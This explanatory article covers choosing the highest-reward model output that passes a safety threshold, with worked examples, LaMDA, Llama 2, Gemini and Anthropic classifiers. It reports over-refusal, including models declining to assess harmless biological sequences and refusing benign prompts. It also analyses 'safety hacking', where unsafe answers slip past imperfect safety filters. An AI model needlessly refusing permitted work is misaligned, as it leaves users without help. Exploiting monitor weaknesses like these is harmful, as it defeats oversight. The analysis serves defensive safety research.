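# Choosing the highest-reward output that passes a safety threshold

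## The problem: the best answer among those that are safe enough

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. The same prompt can therefore produce many different answers, and developers can collect several before showing any to a user. They score the answers for quality and keep the best, or run a safety check and discard those that fail. Constrained selection combines the two by returning the answer with the highest quality score among those whose safety score reaches a fixed minimum.

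Researchers classify this as inference-time alignment, which means it happens while the model is answering and doesn't change the model's weights. The alternative is to retrain the model, which costs more and usually isn't possible for a company that accesses the model through an API.

In symbols, the problem is

> choose y from Y(x) to maximise r(x, y), subject to g(x, y) ≥ b.

Here x is the prompt and Y(x) is the candidate set, the outputs the procedure chooses from. The reward r(x, y) is a numerical rating of how good or helpful the output y is. The safety score g(x, y) is a numerical rating of how safe y is, with higher scores being safer. The threshold b is the lowest safety score the operator accepts, and the candidates that score at least b form the feasible set. The output y can be a piece of text, a robot's next movement, or a whole sequence of actions.

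*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) defines an ideal and a working version of the problem. The ideal version uses a true reward and a true yes-or-no verdict on safety, neither of which anyone can compute. The working version replaces them with two learned models, called proxies, and the safety proxy gives a score between 0 and 1. Every real system solves the working version, so an unsafe answer passes if the safety proxy wrongly scores it above the threshold.

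Five made-up candidates show how the rule behaves.

| Candidate | Reward | Safety score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9.0 | 0.40 |
| B | 7.5 | 0.82 |
| C | 7.0 | 0.97 |
| D | 4.0 | 0.99 |
| E | 8.2 | 0.74 |

With the threshold at 0.70, everything except A passes, and E has the highest reward of the rest. At 0.80, E fails and the procedure chooses B. At 0.90, only C and D pass, and C has the higher reward. At 0.995, nothing passes, so the procedure must abstain. Raising the threshold reduces the reward of the chosen output, by 0.7 from E to B and by another 0.5 from B to C. The procedure chooses D only when the threshold is above 0.97 and no higher than 0.99. The operator then gives up three points of reward for a safety score 0.02 higher than C's.

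How far an output's safety score exceeds the threshold doesn't affect the choice. At a threshold of 0.80, C's 0.97 gives it no advantage over B's 0.82, because both pass. The rule differs in this way from a weighted sum of the two scores, which people often use for the same purpose. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, studied both on a simulated robot arm. Their controller samples up to 75 short action sequences, predicts the result of each in a physics simulator, and gives each a safety score and a task-progress score. When the controller adds the two scores with equal weights, it can execute an action that it predicts to be unsafe, because good progress outweighs the penalty. Their "safety-first" variant keeps only the actions with no predicted violation and takes the one with the most progress, which is the constrained problem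 above.

### Where the two scores come from

The reward usually comes from a model trained on human comparisons. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, set out the standard recipe. Annotators see two answers to one prompt and mark the better one. A neural network then learns to give each answer a number R such that

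> probability that people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂).

If the rewards in the table came from such a model, people would prefer B to C about 62% of the time. That prediction depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Adding 100 to every reward would leave all the predictions the same, so the scale has no natural zero. This doesn't affect ranking, but a threshold such as "at least 7" would have no fixed meaning, because shifting the scale could change which outputs pass.

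Safety models therefore need a fixed reference point. They can score each answer by its cost, which is a safety score with the sign reversed, so a higher cost means more harm. Annotators label each answer as safe or unsafe, in addition to comparing answers, and training treats each label as a comparison with an imaginary answer whose cost is zero. A positive cost then means the model predicts that annotators would call the answer unsafe more often than safe, which makes zero a sensible limit. *Safe RLHF* (Dai et al., 2023) uses separate models for helpfulness and harm in this way. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a language model to earn a high score from a reward model.

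A classifier can also supply the safety score. Wachi and colleagues used Llama Guard 3, a model that Meta built to detect unsafe content, set the threshold at 0.95, and ranked the answers that passed with the reward model from Safe RLHF. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh (2025), in *Safety Game*, instead ask the language model itself whether a candidate answer is potentially harmful, and compare the probabilities it gives to "yes" and "no". This needs no second model and takes little compute, but it works less well on a weak model. With the smallest of their five models, which has about a billion parameters, their method let through more harmful answers than any of the six rankings they compared it with, on a benchmark of 440 unsafe requests. The same selection procedure let through fewer when Llama Guard 3 supplied the scores.

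Outside chat, scores come from more varied sources. The robot controller gets its scores from a simulator. *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) lists human feedback, feedback from the task environment and pre-trained reward models as possible sources. Because the sources differ, a score of 0.80 from one safety model need not mean the same as 0.80 from another, and it is not necessarily an 80% chance of being safe. Operators therefore have to set the threshold b for the particular model they use, normally on a calibration set of held-out prompts.

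### Why nobody searches every answer

The largest possible candidate set contains every sequence of tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and answers of 100 tokens, there are 100,000¹⁰⁰, or 10⁵⁰⁰, sequences. Even much smaller sets are too large to search exhaustively. *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a survey of translation systems, points out that a vocabulary of 32,000 and a limit of 20 words allow more translations than there are atoms in the observable universe.

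Size alone does not settle the matter, since a clever search can skip most of the space. *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (2019) describes an algorithm that is guaranteed to find the single most probable translation under a model. It relies on the fact that every added token multiplies the probability by a number no greater than one. The score of a partial translation can therefore never rise, and once it falls below the best complete translation found so far, the algorithm can discard the partial translation along with all its continuations. (Even so, the method was too slow for everyday translation. It also turned up an awkward fact: the most probable translation was often the empty one.)

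Rewards and safety scores have no such property. A dull opening can lead to an excellent answer, and a harmless first paragraph can lead to instructions for making a poison. A partial answer's current score doesn't limit how high the finished answer can score, so the search can't use it to rule out a branch. Peng and colleagues, writing about safety, similarly say that searching the response space could be infeasible because the space is combinatorial and the cost function has no explicit form to exploit.

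So practical systems consider fewer candidates. Some sample a modest number of complete answers and choose from those. Others prune during generation. Beam search keeps a few promising partial answers and extends them, tree search simulates possible continuations, and token masking removes forbidden tokens at each step. Pruning for reward or safety needs a value function, which predicts from a partial answer how the finished one will score. The accuracy of that prediction limits how good the result can be.

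*Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (2025) describes the drawback of each approach for the simpler task of meeting a constraint without maximising a reward. Drawing complete answers and rejecting those that violate the constraint preserves the relative probabilities of the rest. But if a fraction G of draws is acceptable, each accepted answer takes about 1/G draws. Token masking avoids these wasted draws but only approximates the distribution that rejection would give.

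### Best-of-N and the distance from the original model

The simplest way to choose among complete answers is best-of-N. The system samples N answers from the reference model (the unmodified language model) and returns the one with the highest reward. Constrained best-of-N first removes the answers below the safety threshold. If the five candidates above were the samples, best-of-5 would return A, the least safe, and constrained best-of-5 with a threshold of 0.80 would return B.

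Selection changes what users see, and researchers measure the change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each answer, they divide the probability that the selection procedure returns it by the probability that the reference model produces it, and take the logarithm. The divergence is the average of these logarithms, weighted by how often the procedure returns each answer. It is zero when selection changes nothing, and it grows as the procedure concentrates on answers that the reference model rarely gives.

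Suppose that the reference model produces each of the five candidates 20% of the time, and that the procedure can see all five. Returning a random one of B, C and D, the three that pass at 0.80, gives a divergence of log(5/3), about 0.51 with natural logarithms. Always returning B gives log 5, about 1.61. The filter accounts for 0.51 of that and the ranking for the other 1.10. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) shows more generally that, among all the ways of obeying a constraint without exception, rejecting the samples that break it stays closest to the original model, with a divergence of minus the logarithm of the acceptance rate. Any further choice the system makes among the accepted answers adds its own divergence.

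For plain best-of-N, *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives an upper bound on the divergence of log N − (N − 1)/N. The bound is 1.40 for ten samples, 2.05 for twenty and 4.55 for 256, so it grows slowly, while the computation needed grows in proportion to N. The bound can be far above the actual divergence. For example, if a model gives the same answer every time, the divergence is zero at any N because there is nothing to select from. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) accounts for this with another upper bound, the average of log[(1 − (1 − p)^N)/p], where p is the reference model's probability for the answer returned. This logarithm is close to log N for a very rare answer and falls to zero for a certain one. The same paper proposes a tighter estimator, because this bound overshoots by (N − 1)/N for rare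 answers.

How far the output drifts matters mainly because the scoring models are imperfect. Peng and colleagues give this as a reason for penalising KL divergence in ordinary RLHF, because the penalty keeps training from over-optimising a reward model that may be inaccurate. The possible gain from drift is also limited. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) recounts a result that caps the gain in expected true reward by the square root of the divergence. It adds that there has been little theory about selection with a learned, imperfect reward, which is what every deployed system uses.

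### How often something passes, and what to do when nothing does

Let q be the probability that a single sampled answer reaches the threshold. If the samples are independent, all N fail with probability (1 − q)^N, so the chance that at least one passes is

> 1 − (1 − q)^N.

For q = 0.2 this is about 89% with ten samples and 99% with twenty. For q = 0.01 it is under 10% with ten samples and 18% with twenty, and the operator would need 299 samples to reach 95%. The formula assumes independent samples, so it does not apply to beam search or tree search, which produce candidates that share their openings.

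The pass rate q belongs to one prompt and one threshold, so applying the formula to an average pass rate can also be misleading. Suppose half of all prompts have a pass rate of 0.4 and the other half have a pass rate of zero. The average is 0.2, which suggests 99% success at twenty samples, but half the prompts will fail however many samples are drawn. A request for something dangerous, put to a model that tends to comply, may well have a pass rate of zero.

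The reward model ranks only the answers that pass the safety threshold. If each answer passes with probability q = 0.2 and the operator samples N = 10 answers, two pass on average, so the operator gets roughly best-of-2 instead of best-of-10.

When no answer is safe enough, the system abstains by returning a refusal or some other fixed fallback. *StepCOPS* (2026) takes a similar approach to choosing among whole language-model policies instead of single answers. It picks the policy with the best average performance among those whose certified floor is high enough. If none qualifies, it abstains or uses a baseline that the operator specified in advance.

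Adding a fixed refusal to the candidates makes abstention an ordinary choice. Suppose this refusal, F, has reward 0 and safety score 1.00. At a threshold of 0.995 the rule now returns F, and at the lower thresholds nothing changes, because the real answers have higher rewards. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh build their method around this idea. They measure each candidate's helpfulness and risk as differences from the refusal's, so the refusal scores zero on both. The problem then always has a solution that is never worse than refusing.

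If the safety model scores the refusal F like any other text, F might itself miss a very strict threshold, so it is safer to exempt it. If the reward model scores polite refusals too highly, it may rank F above a safe and useful answer, and the user is then refused needlessly.

Abstaining more often makes a system safer to the extent that its safety score distinguishes unsafe cases from safe ones. *Counterfactual Tool Ranking under Utility, Cost, and Privilege Constraints* (2026) reports an experiment in which an automated agent either picks a tool for a task or abstains. One selection method acted on 73% of tasks, succeeded on 58% and caused an unsafe outcome on 0.50%. A more cautious version acted on 44% and succeeded on 38%, but caused an unsafe outcome on 0.62%. The extra caution mostly discarded good cases because it did not pick out the dangerous ones, such as those with out-of-date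 approvals. An idealised selector with perfect information acted on 61% of tasks and got all of them right.

### Four constraints that sound alike

So far "safe enough" has meant that each returned output reaches the threshold. Much of the literature means something else by it. The differences are easiest to see with costs, where an answer's cost is 1 minus its safety score and the limit is 0.20, which matches a threshold of 0.80. The costs are 0.60 for A, 0.18 for B, 0.03 for C, 0.01 for D and 0.26 for E. Suppose the procedure can also choose at random among the candidates, with whatever probabilities give the highest expected reward.

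| Constraint | Best choice | Mean reward | Mean cost | Share of outputs over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every output costs at most 0.20 | always B | 7.50 | 0.18 | 0% |
| Average cost is at most 0.20 | E 74%, C 26% | 7.89 | 0.20 | 74% |
| At most 10% of outputs cost more than 0.20 | A 10%, B 90% | 7.65 | 0.22 | 10% |
| With probability one, the output costs at most 0.20 | always B | 7.50 | 0.18 | 0% |

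The average constraint gives the strangest result, because users can get E about three times out of four even though E fails the per-output threshold. If E appears with probability p and C otherwise, the mean cost is 0.26p + 0.03(1 − p), which reaches the limit of 0.20 at p ≈ 0.74. C's very low cost offsets E's high one. The mean reward is then about 7.89, better than B's 7.5.

A limit on the probability of violation has a different problem. It restricts how often violations occur but not how large they are, so the best use of the permitted 10% is A, the most harmful candidate. The resulting mixture breaks the average limit, while the mixture of E and C breaks the probability limit, so neither constraint implies the other. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also says that the two formulations are not equivalent, though a suitable choice of cost can make an average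 limit imply a probabilistic one. The simplest choice is a cost of 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, which makes the average cost equal to the violation rate.

"Almost surely" means "with probability one". For a choice from a short list, an almost-sure constraint is the same as a constraint on every output, as the table shows. The two can differ when a system acts in many steps. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish an almost-sure limit on the total cost of a run from an almost-sure limit on the cost of each step. A run with step costs of 0.15, 0 and 0.04 stays within a total limit of 0.20 but breaks a limit of 0.10 per step. The meaning of "almost surely safe" therefore depends on which cost is limited. The guarantee also covers only the cost that the system can compute, which comes from a learned model.

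*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) gives a small example of how much the wording of a safety limit matters. Each time an agent goes left, it gains one unit of reward and takes one unit of damage. Going right ends the run. If damage must never exceed 5, the best plan is to go left exactly five times. If damage must average no more than 5, the best plan is to go left with probability 5/6 at each turn. Both plans average five units of damage, but under the second, about one run in six ends with no damage and about one in three exceeds five. Kim and Jang (2026), in *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates*, found the same pattern in less artificial settings such as medical treatment and equipment maintenance. In one set of strategies, every strategy's mean cost was within the budget, but several had more than a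 fifth of their cost distribution above it.

People use averages mostly for convenience, even though a limit on the average can let individual unsafe responses through. The aim in Safe RLHF is to make every response safe, but that is hard to guarantee, so the method limits expected cost instead. Because average reward and average cost can be added together, a training algorithm can subtract a penalty for cost from the reward and otherwise run as usual. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) keeps this trade-off between reward and cost but applies it while a frozen model is answering.

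Peng and colleagues call the resulting problem "safety compensation". In their example, a model answers two prompts, one with a cost of −10 and the other with a cost of 5, where any cost up to zero counts as safe. The average is −2.5, so the model passes even though its second answer is unsafe. They also found the problem in real training, using a model whose average cost was already below the limit although nearly half its answers were unsafe. Further training with the average constraint did not make the model safer, because the constraint was already satisfied. They propose replacing every negative cost with zero before averaging, so that very safe answers can't offset unsafe ones. The average in the two-prompt example then becomes 2.5, and the model fails.

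The effect of an average limit also depends on what is averaged. Peng and colleagues worry about averaging across prompts, where one user's safe answer can offset another user's harmful one. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh average within a single prompt, over a random choice among its candidates, as in the mixture of E and C. They consider this an advantage over a threshold and report a result that supports it. On the 440 unsafe requests, each with 16 ready-made responses, they gave both methods the same Llama Guard 3 scores. Humans judged the response safe on 338 requests with the best fixed threshold and on 419 with the average limit. The gain came from responses that the classifier was unsure about and that humans had labelled safe. This is good evidence that a threshold can reject acceptable answers when the classifier overestimates their risk. It is weaker evidence for averaging in general, because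 the average limit would also have let the borderline responses through if they had been harmful.

Deploying such a mixture also carries a risk. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh suggest that operators who need the same output every time can fix the random seed or return the candidate with the largest probability in the mixture. In the five-candidate example, that candidate is E. The system would then return E every time, at a cost of 0.26, and violate both the average limit and the threshold.

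## LaMDA, Llama 2 and the Gemini app: a safety filter followed by a quality ranking

Google built this rule into LaMDA, a family of conversation models with between 2 billion and 137 billion parameters. The system discards every candidate reply whose predicted safety falls below a threshold, ranks the rest by quality and sends the top one to the user (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, *LaMDA*, 2022). In August 2022 Google began letting small groups of users in the United States try LaMDA through an app called AI Test Kitchen, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google begins rolling out its AI Test Kitchen machine learning app* (2022).

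### How LaMDA scores its candidates

The same model writes the responses and scores them. After a response is complete, the system appends the name of an attribute, such as "sensible" or "unsafe", and reads off the probability that the model gives to the desired rating. The model has already processed the conversation and the response by then, so each score costs only a few extra tokens. The safety score decides which candidates stay. Three other scores decide their order:

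> quality = 3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting).

A sensible response fits the context and doesn't contradict anything said earlier. A specific response wouldn't fit many other conversations. If a user says they love Eurovision, for example, "Me too" isn't specific. An interesting response is likely to catch someone's attention or make them curious. Google gave sensibleness three times the weight of each of the other two because that worked well on all its measures.

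Suppose a bland reply has probabilities of 0.95, 0.20 and 0.05 on the three attributes, and a livelier one has 0.85, 0.80 and 0.30. The livelier reply wins by 3.65 to 3.10, although ranking by sensibleness alone would have picked the bland one. Thoppilan and colleagues mention that a program can score 70% on sensibleness by answering every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "Ok". Such replies will rarely fail a safety filter either, so the ranking has to reward more than caution.

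Before any tuning, LaMDA sampled 16 independent candidates and returned the one with the best score for likelihood and length. The paper gives the number of candidates only for the untuned model and doesn't give the safety threshold. Outsiders therefore can't work out how often LaMDA's filter rejected a candidate, or how much a stricter threshold would have reduced quality.

### What LaMDA's safety score measures

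Crowdworkers held 8,000 conversations with LaMDA, totaling about 48,000 turns. Some were ordinary chats, some touched on sensitive topics, and in some the crowdworkers tried to provoke the model into breaking its rules. Three other crowdworkers checked each response against a list of rules covering risks of harm (including medical and financial advice), unjust treatment of groups of people, and misinformation. A response counted as safe if, for every rule, at least two of the three raters said the response did not break it.

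This is a separate majority vote on each rule, so a response can count as safe even when all three raters object to it, if each objects to a different rule. The label also has only two values, so a threshold on the resulting score limits how likely raters are to object but doesn't distinguish a mildly rude reply from instructions for hurting someone. Thoppilan and colleagues acknowledge that their scale is coarse and that they wrote the rules with American society in mind.

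### How much safer LaMDA became

Google tested safety on 1,458 turns from the conversations in which crowdworkers had tried to provoke the model, and quality on a separate set of dialogues. The results below are for the largest model.

| Version of the 137-billion-parameter model | Safe | Sensible | Specific | Interesting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained only | 88.0% | 80.2% | 49.8% | 15.8% |
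| With quality and safety tuning | 94.6% | 92.8% | 77.1% | 23.2% |
| Full LaMDA, which can also look up facts | 95.2% | 92.3% | 79.0% | 25.7% |

The share of unsafe responses fell from 12% to 5.4%, or from about 175 responses to about 79. The gain in the last row is roughly nine responses, too few to mean much. Tuning improved safety more than size did, since the smallest tuned LaMDA, with 2 billion parameters, scored 93.8% on safety and beat the largest untuned model.

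The improvement in safety can't all be attributed to the filter, because the same tuning step also retrained the part of the model that generates responses. Google scored 2.5 million turns of dialogue for safety and quality, kept 800,000 and trained the model on them, so the candidates were probably safer before filtering. Measuring the filter's own effect would require comparing the same model with the filter on and off. The rise in quality also doesn't show that filtering leaves quality unharmed, because the tuning step introduced the quality ranking too, whereas the untuned model ranked its candidates by likelihood and length.

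The full LaMDA system can search for information and rewrite its draft, a step that Thoppilan and colleagues list after the safety filter and before the final ranking. A safety score applies only to the wording the model scored, so a system that later edits a response needs to score the new version too.

Google added further filters to the public app to detect words and phrases that violate its policies. Google (2022) wrote that its protections had minimised the risk but not eliminated it.

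### Llama 2: a threshold inside the training reward

Meta also used a safety threshold for its Llama 2 chat models, but during training. It trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety because a single model can perform poorly when the two goals conflict (*Llama 2*, 2023).

Up to the fourth version of the chat model, Meta trained with a form of best-of-N. Instead of showing the winning answers to users, it trained the model on them. Meta calls this "rejection sampling", although the method compares answers with one another and not with a fixed minimum. After the fourth version Meta added proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning method in which the model writes one answer per prompt and training makes high-reward answers more likely. The threshold is part of the PPO reward:

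> reward = the safety score, if the prompt carries a risk tag or the safety score is below 0.15;
> reward = the helpfulness score, otherwise.

Both scores lie between 0 and 1. Training then rescales the result without changing the order of the answers, and subtracts a penalty for KL divergence from the original model. Four invented answers show how this differs from a filter that uses the same threshold and ranks by helpfulness.

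| Answer | Safety score | Helpfulness score | Reward, ordinary prompt | Reward, tagged prompt | Filter at 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.14 | 0.90 | 0.14 | 0.14 | removes it |
| Q | 0.16 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.16 | returns it |
| S | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.60 | ranks it last |
| T | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.95 | ranks it second |

On an ordinary prompt, both methods choose Q. P fails the safety threshold, but its Llama 2 reward is 0.14, which is higher than the reward for S, a safe but useless answer. If P and S were the only answers, the filter would return S, even though P would have the higher Llama 2 reward. This happens because the filter removes P, while the Llama 2 reward only switches to P's safety score and compares it with S's helpfulness score on the same scale.

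On a tagged prompt, the reward is the safety score whatever its value, so the threshold has no effect and helpfulness doesn't count. T comes first and S second. Unlike under the constrained rule, extra safety beyond the threshold earns more reward, so a flat refusal would presumably do well.

The two methods also act at different times. The filter checks each response before a user sees it, while the Llama 2 reward is applied during training to make some kinds of answer less likely. The finished model can still produce an answer like P, because the reward scheme doesn't block individual responses.

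Meta reports a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.55 for the 0.15 threshold on its own safety test set. This means 89% of the answers that scored below 0.15 were unsafe, but only 55% of all the unsafe answers scored that low. Out of 1,000 unsafe answers, the threshold would catch 550 and miss 450, and it would also flag about 68 safe answers.

That would be weak as a filter on live responses. It is less of a problem in Llama 2's training because prompts tagged as risky use the safety score as the reward even when the answer is above the threshold. An unsafe answer with a safety score of 0.30 therefore still gets a poor reward on a tagged prompt. On an untagged prompt, the same answer gets its helpfulness score, so training can reinforce it. The precision figure also depends on the test data. Annotators wrote Meta's safety prompts to draw out unsafe behaviour. Unsafe answers are rarer in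 everyday use, so a larger share of the answers below the threshold would be harmless.

### The Gemini app: several drafts, one answer

Google still describes the Gemini app, its general-purpose chatbot, as filtering responses and then ranking them. According to *An overview of the Gemini app*, the model drafts several versions of a response and can draw on search results and uploaded files. Each draft then goes through a safety check against Google's policy guidelines. The app ranks the drafts that pass by quality and shows the highest-scoring version or versions.

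The overview is dated 25 July 2024, and a copy from August 2026 still had that date. Google calls it a living document and says its approach will evolve. The overview is good evidence of how Google explains the app to the public, but weaker evidence of how the newest Gemini models choose their answers.

Google doesn't say how many drafts the app writes, how strict the safety check is or how it measures quality. It also doesn't say what happens when every draft fails. The app could abstain, or it could write new drafts until one passes. Retrying would leave fewer users without an answer, but a draft that passes after many failures is more likely to be an unsafe one that the check missed. Google acknowledges that the app sometimes declines reasonable prompts and sometimes gives inappropriate responses.

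Choosing among drafts is most useful when a good answer lies between refusing and complying. On another page about its approach to Gemini, Google gives the example of a user who asks how to do the Tide Pod challenge, a dangerous stunt involving laundry detergent capsules. Google says the app should explain in general terms what the challenge is and describe the risks, without giving detailed instructions. If one draft contains instructions and another contains only the explanation and the warning, the safety check can remove the first and leave the second. If the app had only the draft with instructions, it could only block it and send a refusal.

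The drafts have to differ for this to work. Meta studied variety when it sampled candidates for training, by changing the temperature. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's token probabilities unchanged, and a higher one makes less probable tokens more likely to appear. *Llama 2* reports that, for the chat model after reinforcement learning, the best temperature for drawing 10 to 100 candidates was between 1.2 and 1.3. The best value shifted during training, so a developer who wants useful alternatives has to retune it whenever the model changes.

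### Classifiers that allow or block a single response

Anthropic, which develops Claude, has published a different design. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a safeguard against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A classifier first assesses the prompt on its own, then assesses the response together with the prompt, in batches of tokens, as Claude writes. If the predicted harm gets too high, the system blocks the response without ranking alternatives or producing a second draft.

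This amounts to constrained best-of-N with N equal to 1. It takes less compute than generating several answers. It also suits products that display text as the model writes it, because a classifier can check the text as it appears, whereas ranking requires complete drafts.

The researchers also chose their threshold in an unusual way, starting from an acceptable refusal rate rather than an acceptable level of danger. They calibrated it on WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots, so that the classifier would refuse 0.1% of them. This gives the operator direct control over the inconvenience to users, but safety then depends on how well the classifier performs at that refusal rate, so the operator has to measure safety separately.

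A later version used two thresholds. A classifier that needed little computation checked all the traffic, with a threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of the attacks in Anthropic's internal tests. It flagged about 10% of the traffic, far too much to refuse. The system passed those exchanges to a more accurate classifier, which made the final decision at a threshold that would flag 0.1% of WildChat if used alone. False alarms at the first stage used extra computing time but didn't affect users. In the final design, the first stage is a probe, a very small classifier that reads internal activations Claude has already computed. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that this design adds about 1% extra computation, compared with 23.7% for the company's first system.

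### What a stricter threshold costs in refusals

Harmful requests are rare, so even a very accurate filter may refuse more harmless requests than harmful ones. Suppose that 100 requests in a million are harmful. At one threshold, a classifier blocks 90 of them and wrongly refuses 0.05% of the harmless ones, which is about 500. At a stricter threshold, it blocks 95 and wrongly refuses 0.10%, or about 1,000. The stricter threshold therefore adds about 100 unnecessary refusals for each additional harmful request it blocks. That may be justified when the harm is someone building a nerve agent, but hardly when it is only swearing.

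Anthropic recently measured how often its safety classifiers refuse harmless queries. Its first system raised the refusal rate on these queries by 0.38 percentage points, while the new system refused 0.05% of them over a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. Cunningham and colleagues instead describe the 0.05% as the share of all traffic that the new system flagged in a shadow deployment, which normally means that a classifier runs on live traffic without acting on its decisions. That share would include any harmful requests the system caught, so the harmless requests it flagged made up at most 0.05% of traffic. The new system also resisted attacks better in Anthropic's tests, so the improvement didn't come from relaxing the threshold. A more accurate classifier can refuse fewer harmless requests and also miss fewer harmful ones, whereas moving the threshold of an existing classifier reduces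 one kind of error but increases the other.

An average over all traffic also doesn't show which users are wrongly refused. When Meta trained Llama 2 with all of its safety data, the model wrongly refused only about 0.05% of the prompts in its helpfulness test sets. Meta then tried 210 harmless prompts that it had written to look dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack", a sweet. The model wrongly refused these much more often, and the rate rose as Meta added safety data. The average helpfulness score stayed the same, so a developer who watched only that score would have missed these refusals.

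People who work on sensitive subjects can face frequent refusals. For *BioFirewall*, a biosecurity screening system, researchers asked several models to screen 200 biological sequences, half of them harmless and half standing in for toxins. *BioFirewall* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5 declined to assess 37 of the 100 harmless sequences and 57 of the 100 toxin stand-ins. Claude Opus 4.8 declined 18 harmless sequences and 71 stand-ins, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 declined none. The task was to tell the two groups apart, so every refusal was a failure, even on the toxin stand-ins. The counts don't separate refusals by the model itself from blocks by an outside classifier, so they can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 0.05%. But they show that a biologist can have a much worse experience than the average user.

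Writing several drafts can prevent some of these refusals if the filter's mistakes on them are independent, but often they aren't. Llama 2 sometimes misjudged harmless prompts because they contained a word such as "bomb", and a filter that reacts to the subject in the same way may reject every draft. If the classifier blocks the prompt before the model starts writing, extra drafts can't help. When the request is dangerous, each extra draft is another chance for an unsafe answer to get past the filter.

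## The 2026 safety-hacking study: when the safety filter makes mistakes

An extra draft does more damage when the drafts that the filter wrongly accepted tend to rank higher on quality. Wachi and colleagues use the term "safety hacking" for cases where the system returns an unsafe output that passed the learned safety filter. This can happen without anyone attacking the system, but never when the system abstains. The name extends "reward hacking", in which a system earns a high score from a reward model without doing what its designers wanted.

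The study distinguishes the filter's mistakes from the ranking's effect on how often they are returned. Suppose a model writes 1,000 answers to one prompt, the filter accepts 800, and 20 of those are unsafe. The accepted set has a contamination of 20/800, or 2.5%. A system that picked at random among accepted answers would return an unsafe one 2.5% of the time, however many samples it drew. A system that returns the highest-reward answer could return unsafe answers much more or less often, depending on where those 20 rank. Amplification is any increase above 2.5% that the ranking causes.

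### How a rare unsafe answer wins

The mathematics depends on how many accepted answers get very high rewards. Pick any reward level t. Let a be the probability that a single sample is safe, accepted and scored above t, and let u be the same probability for an unsafe sample. If at least one of the N samples is an unsafe accepted answer above t, and no safe accepted answer is above t, the unsafe one must win. The chance of safety hacking is therefore at least

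> (1 − a)^N − (1 − a − u)^N.

The first term is the probability that no safe accepted sample scores above t. The second subtracts the probability that no accepted sample, safe or unsafe, scores above t. The bound holds for every t, so it is tightest at the t that makes it largest. Swapping the roles of safe and unsafe gives an upper bound of 1 − (1 − u)^N + (1 − u − a)^N.

Suppose 1% of samples are unsafe answers that the filter accepts and that score above every safe accepted answer. Then a is zero and the lower bound becomes 1 − 0.99^N, which is about 10% at N = 10, 63% at N = 100 and 99% at N = 500. The risk can be high even if some safe answers score above the unsafe ones. If 0.1% of samples are safe answers that also exceed the level, the bound at N = 100 only drops to 57%.

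As N grows, the selected answer's reward rises, so the risk of safety hacking depends on whether safe or unsafe answers are more common at very high rewards, in the upper tail of the reward distribution. Wachi and colleagues prove that the chance of safety hacking approaches 100% if there is a rising reward level above which the expected number of safe samples shrinks to zero while the expected number of unsafe ones grows without limit. When safe answers have the heavier upper tail, extra samples can make the system safer.

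A reward model could produce the bad case just by being less reliable on unsafe text. Suppose its errors follow a bell curve, with a wider spread on unsafe answers that pass the filter than on safe ones. As N grows, an unsafe answer eventually gets the highest reward, however much worse it is, because the true gap in quality stays fixed while the largest error keeps growing. That error grows very slowly, in proportion to the square root of log N, so this can take far more samples than anyone would draw.

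The result applies to each prompt separately. If the condition holds for 5% of prompts, the overall rate of safety hacking ends up at 5% or more at large N, even if the system handles every other prompt perfectly.

### Why a low average error doesn't prevent it

Developers usually judge a safety or reward model by its average error on typical outputs. Wachi and colleagues built a two-answer example to show that models can do well on this measure and still cause an unsafe answer to be selected. The reference model gives an unsafe answer with small probability ε and a safe one otherwise. Both the safety model and the reward model score the safe answer perfectly. The safety model gives the unsafe answer exactly the threshold score b, so it passes, and the reward model overrates it by a small amount ξ, which puts it ahead of the safe answer. The unsafe answer is therefore selected whenever it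 appears among the N samples, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − ε)^N.

The root-mean-square errors of the two models are b√ε and ξ√ε. With ε = 0.0001, b = 0.95 and ξ = 0.1, these are 0.0095 and 0.001, so both models would look very accurate. A test on 1,000 random answers would have about a 90% chance of containing no unsafe answer. But with 30,000 samples, the system would return the unsafe answer about 95% of the time. The size of the overrating hardly matters, because the ranking uses only the order of the rewards.

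Accurate filters are still useful, because the number of samples needed for near-certain failure grows in proportion to 1/ε. At N = 256, the same system would return the unsafe answer only about 2.5% of the time. But the example shows that no level of average accuracy is good enough for every N.

### A simulation with three kinds of answer

Wachi and colleagues then simulated a case where the safe answers are better and far more common, but the reward model is unreliable on the unsafe ones.

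| Kind of answer | Share of samples | Safety score | True reward | Spread of reward error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, accepted | 39% | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Unsafe, accepted | 1% | 0.90 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Unsafe, rejected | 60% | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

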